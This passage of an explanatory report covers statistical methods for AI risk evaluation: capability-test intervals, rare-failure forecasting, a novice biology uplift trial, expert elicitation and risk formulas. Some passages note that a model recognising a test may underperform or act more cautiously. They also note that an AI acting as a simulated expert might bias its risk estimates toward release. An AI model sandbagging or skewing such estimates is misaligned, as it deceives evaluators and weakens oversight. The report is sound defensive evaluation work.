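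The answer also depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that only the test results determine the interval. If the developer's previous model had completed 8 of 20 similar tasks, and the developer gave that record the same weight as the new results, the probability that the new model's success rate exceeds 50% would drop to about 0.70. Running more tasks would reduce the influence of the prior. If the model kept succeeding 60% of the time, the whole Wilson interval would be above 50% after about 100 tasks.

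### Related questions and repeated attempts

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. But test designers often write several questions about one text or build several challenges around one piece of software. A model that understands the text will tend to get all of the questions about it right, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, his adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The effect can be worse on a small test. If the 40 hacking tasks came in ten groups of four, and the model always passed or failed a whole group together, the developer would have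 only ten independent results, six of them successes. The Wilson interval would widen to 31–83%, and the probability of exceeding the threshold would fall to 0.73.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjustment also produces intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. Of the methods they compared on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups was reliable however many questions there were. The two papers are compatible, since Miller's real examples had thousands of questions, but the Bayesian model is the safer choice for a test of 40 tasks.

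Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones. Language models give different answers to the same question, and repetition averages out that variation, but it can't make up for a narrow selection of tasks. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited repetition reduces it by only two thirds, which narrows the confidence interval by about 42%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes that testers stop sampling answers once a Bayesian interval reaches a width chosen in advance.

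A developer can compare a new model with the last one more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each question. This works because models tend to do badly on the same questions. According to Miller's formula, it halves the variance of the comparison without requiring more questions if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

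### Pooling results from several tests

When tasks are expensive, testers may have only a handful of results from each of several related tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a method for this situation, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, and notes that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The paper also criticizes developers' frameworks for setting thresholds as single values. If the threshold is 25% correct answers and the margin of error is several points, it makes little sense to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky.

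Luettgau and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which assumes that success rates on related tests come from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results together. A low score on one reasoning test then slightly lowers the estimate for another. This is called partial pooling, and it affects tests with little data the most. They say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per test, where conventional methods become unreliable. Unlike Bowyer and colleagues, they prefer mildly informative priors, arguing that testers usually know something about how a model will perform and can state it openly for others to criticise.

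In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got 47% on coding tasks and 84% on reasoning tasks. A simple average of all the results is about 78%, because 6,768 of them were for reasoning and only 1,257 were for coding. The hierarchical model instead estimated overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. This estimate better reflects how uneven Claude's abilities were. For a threshold on coding, however, the 47% is more useful than either average.

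Pooling can also hide the dangerous abilities a safety tester is looking for. If a model is mediocre at most hacking tasks but exceptional at one, and there are few results for that one, the method will pull the estimate for that task down towards the rest. The paper also treats two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule can mislead when there are very few results, because an interval may then be so wide that it contains almost any other, even if the models are not alike.

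### Failures too rare to see

For some behaviours the threshold is far below 50%. For example, a developer may need to know that a model almost never gives dangerous instructions. Testers may see no failures, but the true failure rate q could still be above zero, however many trials they run. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n.

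After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, testers would see no failures in 300 trials about three times out of four. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails. The trials also have to be independent, so three million minor variations on fifty prompts would not be enough.

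Even a failure rate of one in a million queries may be too high, because companies' models answer billions of queries a day and each billion would produce about 1,000 failures. Testing on this scale before release is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller samples.

A query that fails to produce a dangerous answer once may produce one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces such an answer. Measuring this probability gives information about every query, including those that have not yet caused a failure.

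The next step is to measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the worst flood in a century, suggests these points should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

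For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in a thousand has 1 in 1,000. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. A straight line means it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 50. A test with a thousand queries would contain none that failed more than about once in a thousand attempts, but users sending a hundred thousand queries would probably find one that failed about 2% of the time.

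Risk can also build up even if no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, which matters because an underestimate gives developers false confidence.

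They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer: the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

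The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails. It also fits its line to ten data points and gives no intervals for its forecasts. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence because this takes little computation, although many other sentences would be just as dangerous. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked covered a factor of about a thousand. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would need a factor of a million, over which a small error in the line's slope would become a large error in the forecast. Later work, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), combines extreme value theory with more efficient estimates of each query's risk. This reduces the computation needed, but the forecasts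 still depend on the test queries being representative.

### Errors that more trials do not remove

A model's score depends on how testers use it, since, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the capabilities of frontier systems vary with context, prompting and connected tools. Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by improving the instructions, supplying suitable software or training the model further on the task. If they do this badly, they may conclude that a model lacks a skill that a determined user would find within weeks. The AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 to make the process more systematic.

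Computing time has a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 64% chance of at least one. Models also tend to do better when they can reason for longer, so a score obtained with little computing time may be a poor guide to what an attacker with much more could achieve.

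Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions and answers appeared in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score partly reflects memory. Automatic graders, which are often other language models, can also be too generous, and their mistakes do not average out. For example, a grader that accepts 10% of failed attempts and rejects 5% of successful ones would turn a true success rate of 48% into a measured 51%, above the developer's 50% threshold. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for measuring how reliable such graders are. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), however, the usual practice is still to calculate statistics from the uncorrected grades or to report no uncertainty.

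A test can also be too easy. If a model passes all 50 tasks, its true success rate on tasks like those is at least 94% with 95% confidence. That estimate is precise, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on harder tasks.

A model that recognises a test might also act more cautiously than in ordinary use, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task. Either would make it seem safer. More trials of the same kind would only measure its test behaviour more accurately. Luettgau and colleagues note that a statistical model can include the testing conditions as a variable and estimate their effect. That helps only with conditions that testers can vary, and they cannot easily make the AI model certain that nobody is testing it.

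Weak elicitation, small budgets and deliberate underperformance all lower scores, which supports OpenAI's practice of treating a score as a lower bound on ability. The bound holds only if testers have dealt with contamination and generous grading, which raise scores. It also applies to what the model can do by itself, not to how much it helps a person.

### A trial with 153 novices

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions about solving laboratory problems in the experts' own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly. The trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, was the largest of its kind.

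The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

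Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a hierarchical model like the one in *HiBayES*. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, although the observed ratio was below 1, because partial pooling drew the estimate towards the tasks on which the AI group had done better. The AI group also got further through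 the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis carries less weight than the main outcome because the researchers planned it after seeing how few people had finished.

### What the interval rules out

A study can find no significant difference even if AI has a large effect. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. It is evidence against an increase by a factor of three or more.

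The trial could not exclude the effect it was designed to detect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.15. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval. Far fewer people succeeded than either set of estimates implied, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

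The same data are more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. A Wilson-type interval for that difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. This excludes both the 22-point gain assumed in the plan and the 15-point gain that the forecasters predicted. A developer could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not enable large numbers of beginners to complete this work in eight weeks, but not that the models left the risk unchanged, because doubling a small probability of success may matter a great deal.

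The interval covers only chance variation between participants, but the trial also had systematic errors. It left out two steps that would normally make the work harder, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

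The result may also be out of date. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reported a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41% rather than 21%. These 29 may have been more able than the others, so correct advice might not have helped everyone as much. Even so, many participants failed partly because the models gave them wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models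 from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Other kinds of uplift study give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved 57 novices who worked only on computers. According to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. The same comparison includes an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly, because answering written questions and carrying out a procedure by hand are different outcomes. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each stage of the work and each level of expertise.

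Developers cannot run an eight-week trial with 153 volunteers for every release, so some run much smaller ones. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developer gave novices five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam gave less assistance than Kimi K3 in this sample, but that the difference was not statistically significant and the trial involved no laboratory work. The developer used the result as one input in assessing how much risk the release would add. Even a precise version of this trial would measure only how Beam's assistance compares with Kimi K3's.

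METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that made a similar comparison in a different field. Participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids the need to find people willing to work without AI, but it leaves out any uplift the older model already provided. Jackson and colleagues' objection to comparing new models with earlier ones applies here too, because 1.8-fold gains from each of four successive releases would amount to more than a tenfold gain, which no single trial would show.

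## How do experts turn a test score into a probability?

A test score shows which tasks an AI model completed, but a risk model requires the probability that an attacker will complete a particular step, such as writing working malware, with the AI's help. No formula yet converts a score into that probability, so analysts ask experts in the field to estimate it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method, called expert elicitation, to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

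*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes elicitation as partly a way to make up for weak tests. If tests reproduced real attacks more closely, experts would have to guess less. The paper also notes that a meaningful estimate requires knowledge of both AI and the field in question, which few people have.

### The question and the four-part answer

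Murray and colleagues ask each expert to imagine a model that can solve a certain benchmark task more than nine times out of ten but would usually fail at anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if the attacker had that model. Experts should consider the general abilities such a model would have, not only the skill that the task requires. They repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A curve drawn through the answers then gives a probability for any model with a known score, so analysts don't need a new panel for every release.

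The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. First they study the material and write down their own estimates and reasons. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who concentrates on the largest disagreements. After the discussion, they revise their estimates privately, and the analysts combine the revised figures mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree or change their minds.

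For each estimate, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it is slow. For a scenario with twelve uncertain steps and five difficulty levels, each expert would have to supply 240 numbers, then reconsider them after the discussion. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers don't ask experts about AI's effect on steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

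They also tested whether an expert would notice bad figures. They gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve estimates of how often attackers succeed without AI and warned him that some values might be false. They had falsified three of the estimates, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance that attackers run their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The test involved only one expert. It also covered only attacks without AI, for which past incidents offer some guidance, while no such record exists for a hypothetical model.

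### From four numbers to a distribution

The next step is to convert each answer into a probability distribution. Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and can lean in either direction. Its density is proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1)

where α and β control its shape. It peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), and its mean is α/(α + β).

Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, with a plausible range of 25% to 60%, and the expert is 80% confident in that range. A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so it cannot always match every answer exactly, and the analyst looks for the closest fit. Beta(5, 7) fits well here because it peaks at 40% and has 79% of its probability between 25% and 60%. Its mean is 42%, slightly above the best guess, because the expert's range extends further above 40% than below it.

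The distribution can be read as a count of successes and failures, like the results of a capability test. Beta(5, 7) is what someone with no prior opinion would believe after watching ten real attempts, four of which succeeded. These attempts are hypothetical, so how much weight the estimate gets depends on the expert's stated confidence. If the expert had been only 50% confident in the same range, the estimate would count as much as about two observed attempts.

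The range expresses epistemic uncertainty about the average success rate, not how much success varies from one attack to another. For quantities that can exceed 1, such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars, Murray and colleagues use a stretched version of the beta distribution called the PERT distribution. With a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

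### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried an early version of the procedure on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a crime group has already used targeted phishing to get into the systems of a large US company in the S&P 500, and now has to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

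The test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five challenges relevant to malware, with solve times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered all the questions. The answers of two were excluded because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. The online workshop lasted two hours. Experts had 15 minutes for each challenge, including five for discussion, and gave a single probability instead of a range. They worked in two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. The table shows the average final answers of the five experts whose published estimates cover every challenge.

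| Hardest challenge the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

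The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so such a model would help them greatly. Group B argued that the challenges are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

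This argument is about what the Cybench score means, so a more precise score would not settle it. The researchers therefore recommend tests that measure the step more directly, such as uplift studies, and say that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't help.

Some of the gap may have come from the procedure, because each group heard only its own members. After discussing the fourth challenge, one expert in Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, while one in Group B lowered theirs slightly. The gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. With so few people, one persuasive speaker could have caused much of the difference.

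The pilot had other weaknesses. The challenges came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time. The order was also imperfect. Unbreakable took the fastest team almost three times as long as Network Tools but got a slightly lower average estimate, and one expert explained that it was more tedious than creative. Participants also made different assumptions about the company's defences, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve a challenge consistently or only once. The later methodology's nine-out-of-ten rule removes the last of these ambiguities.

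### What happens when models pass the whole test

Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. In late 2024, the best models could reliably solve most of the challenges that had taken human teams up to about half an hour, but only a few harder ones. The rising scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises suggest that models have improved greatly since then.

The curve gives every model that solves all the challenges the same estimate, about 58% in the pilot, even if one is much more capable than another. The experts also assumed that the model would fail at anything harder, which is no longer true, so their figure may be too low for newer models.

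Saturation also moves every leading model to the part of the curve where the experts disagree most. The groups' estimates differed by less than three points on the easiest challenge and by 34 points on the hardest. Extending the curve would require harder tasks and a new round of expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues have since added a second cyber benchmark, BountyBench.

### Combining experts who disagree

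There are several ways to merge the experts' answers, and the choice of method can affect the result more than any one expert's opinion. For example, one expert might put the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100.

The linear average adds up the probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

With equal weights, this gives about 1 in 200, half the higher estimate and 50 times the lower one. It is the right answer if one of the two experts is correct and nobody knows which.

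The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds together:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂

This gives about 1 in 1,000, which is a factor of ten from each expert's estimate. The method makes more sense if experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If any expert answers zero, the result is zero, whatever the others answer.

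Another approach, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. All the experts first answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Each expert gives ranges, and scores highly if the ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as the expert claimed. Experts with very poor calibration may get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to take a linear average of the experts' estimates.

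| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear average, equal weights | 1 in 200 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 1 in 1,000 |
| Performance weights, 80% on the lower estimate | 1 in 480 |
| Performance weights, 80% on the higher estimate | 1 in 125 |

If the threshold were 1 in 500, the linear average would put the risk above it and the logarithmic pool would put it below. An analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing the answers. The choice matters much less for probabilities near 50%. For the hardest Cybench challenge, weighting the two groups equally gives 55% with the linear average and 56% with the logarithmic pool.

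Cooke's method depends on good seed questions. AI has not yet caused the kinds of catastrophe that most thresholds describe, so analysts would have to use related questions, such as what forthcoming trials will find. An expert who predicts trial results well may still be poor at judging how often criminals would attempt an attack.

Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight. When they simulate the total risk, they pick an expert at random and use all of that expert's answers together, so that one person's pessimism about several steps stays in the same calculation. This produces a linear pool of whole distributions, also called a mixture.

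A mixture preserves disagreement that a single average hides. Suppose one expert's answer becomes Beta(36, 14), centred on 72%, and another's becomes Beta(19, 31), centred on 38%. Both experts think a value between 50% and 60% is very unlikely. Their mixture has two humps and gives that range a probability of only about 4%, while their logarithmic pool, Beta(27.5, 22.5), has one hump and gives it about half. Both combined distributions have a mean of 55%, so an analyst who reports only the mean reports a value that both experts consider unlikely.

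An average can also depend on who happened to attend. The pilot's overall estimate of 58% for the hardest challenge came from three experts in Group A and two in Group B. With two in Group A and three in Group B, and each group's views unchanged, it would have been about 51%. Reporting the two groups separately, as the pilot did, gives a decision-maker more information.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

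Researchers have used elicitation most ambitiously for biological risk, where they ask about the final outcome instead of one step. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

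The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. Williams and colleagues then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team.

The experts also considered a more direct measure of danger, whether AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate if it did was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. This is surprising, because a model could do well on the test without enabling many non-experts to make a virus. The experts may have assumed that a model as good as top virologists would be dangerous in other ways, or the difference may be noise. The figures are too rough to rank the two indicators.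 The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

The generalists in this study were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events. Their answers were similar to the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament described in Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, except for natural pandemics.

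*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, also estimates that AI could raise the risk of an epidemic. It combines historical cases with expert judgement in a simple model. The model assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. In a survey, six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. The report's agreement with the institute's study is weaker support than it appears, because Righetti co-wrote that study and the institute helped run his survey.

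A later survey gives reason to doubt that experts would revise their estimates as much as they predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices. By then o3 had matched the virologists, so the earlier answers would suggest a risk of around 1.5%, but the median forecast was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the later one may not have known about o3's result. The later question covered a slightly broader set of outbreaks, but that should have raised the estimate, if anything. One explanation is that a test seems less important once a model has passed it and no disaster has followed.

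The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the forecasts running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, ten of them superforecasters, gave a median of 0.18%. Using only their forecasts resembles Cooke's method with all the weight on the top scorers, and here it changed the estimate much less than picking one forecaster over another would have.

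Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices. Thirty left their estimate of the epidemic risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to causing an epidemic.

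The forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to the forecasters having seen each other's predictions. Seeing each other's predictions could produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

### Language models as simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce and slow, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue in *Scalable Delphi* that this would make elicitation cheap enough to use widely. Murray and colleagues built a version with five invented cybersecurity specialists, including a "red team operator" who simulates attacks on large companies and focuses on what works in practice.

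The language model first analyses a benchmark task and describes what else a model that can solve it could probably do. It then estimates the lowest and highest plausible probabilities that the attacker's step succeeds, checks its reasoning for overconfidence, and chooses a final estimate. In the instructions, the researchers tell it that it has been overconfident in the past. They repeat this process with each invented specialist and take a simple average of the estimates.

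In a 2025 technical report, which Murray and colleagues summarise, Quarks and colleagues tested this kind of estimator in four ways. First, they had it predict from a description how long a Cybench challenge had taken the fastest human team, and its predictions reflected differences in difficulty. Second, its estimates of the attacker's success rose as the challenges became harder. Third, when they varied the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences, the estimates moved in the expected direction. Finally, they compared the estimator with the two groups of human experts, and its estimates and reasons closely matched those of one group.

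The first three results show that the estimator behaves sensibly when conditions change, but not that its probabilities are right, since it could pass all three tests with figures that were consistently twice too high. The fourth result is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the human groups disagreed so much that the estimator could hardly have matched both. In a separate comparison, Murray and colleagues found the simulated experts much more doubtful than human experts about how useful a model that had mastered Cybench would be to attackers, because the benchmark contains only capture-the-flag challenges, an argument close to Group B's.

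Murray and colleagues also checked whether the estimator was consistent. They gave it the same AI models' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, which measure similar skills, and its estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the method is stable, though its estimates could still be biased.

Five characters played by one language model are also not five independent experts. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average of n of them is

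σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where σ² is the variance of one expert's error. With five independent experts, the typical error shrinks by 55%. With a correlation of 0.8, it shrinks by only 8%, and adding more characters hardly helps. Human experts who have all read the same research have this problem too, though they at least differ in their working experience.

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the estimator is built in the same way as the systems whose risk it estimates. They call this epistemic circularity. If language models in general misjudge what AI can do for an attacker, the estimator will probably make the same mistake. A more capable model might also recognise that its answer will affect whether a company can release a similar system, and bias its estimate accordingly. Agreement between several language models would not rule out either problem, since they learn from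 much of the same text.

Jackson and colleagues do not think these problems rule out simulated experts, given how few human experts are available, but they want more validation and human oversight. Language models could reasonably produce first estimates for the many steps in a large risk model, and leave the steps that most affect the total to human experts. People would also have to check a random sample of the other steps, because a language model's error could make an important step look unimportant.

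## How are uncertain estimates added up into a total risk?

Each expert estimate covers a single step or quantity, such as the chance of breaking into a network or the cost of a successful attack. To compare a risk with a threshold, analysts have to combine these estimates within each scenario and then add up the risks from all the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study was the first large one to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events, give each a probability and calculate the overall risk.

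### The scenario formula

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year from one misuse scenario as

E[H] = A × f × P × h

where A is the number of actors, f is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. This is Anterola and colleagues' formula with the number of attempts split in two. The split helps because AI can raise the number of attempts in different ways, by attracting new criminals or by letting existing ones work faster.

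The numbers in this example are invented. Four criminal groups each make five attempts a year, or 20 in total. An attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so P, the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, is 0.04. Each success costs the victims $50 million. The expected harm is 20 × 0.04 × $50 million, or $40 million a year.

With the help of an AI model, five groups make six attempts each, and the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. P rises to 0.108, so the expected harm is 30 × 0.108 × $50 million, or $162 million a year. The expected harm quadrupled even though none of the inputs rose by more than half.

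Analysts can also work out how much of the increase came from each factor. The number of attempts rose 1.5-fold and P, the chance of success, rose 2.7-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold increase. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. The logarithm of 1.5 is 29% of the logarithm of 4.05, so the extra attempts account for 29% of the increase and the higher chance of success for 71%.

### Estimating the baseline

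Analysts first estimate a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers have no AI or only AI too weak to help them. They can draw on past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and experts then review the figures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and published one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In this scenario, groups of about ten criminals get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal data and then encrypt the victim's systems.

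To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers in return for a share of the proceeds. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 80 of those attacked companies of this kind. About 40% of the 80 would both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those would get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups. Some of these proportions come from industry surveys and others are guesses, so the researchers gave a range of 1 to 40.

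The number of attempts was harder to estimate because there are few records of failed attacks. From the time an attack takes, the researchers estimated that a group could make 150 attempts a year. Dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gave an estimate of 350. A group that needed one ransom a month to stay in business would have to make about 400. The researchers settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

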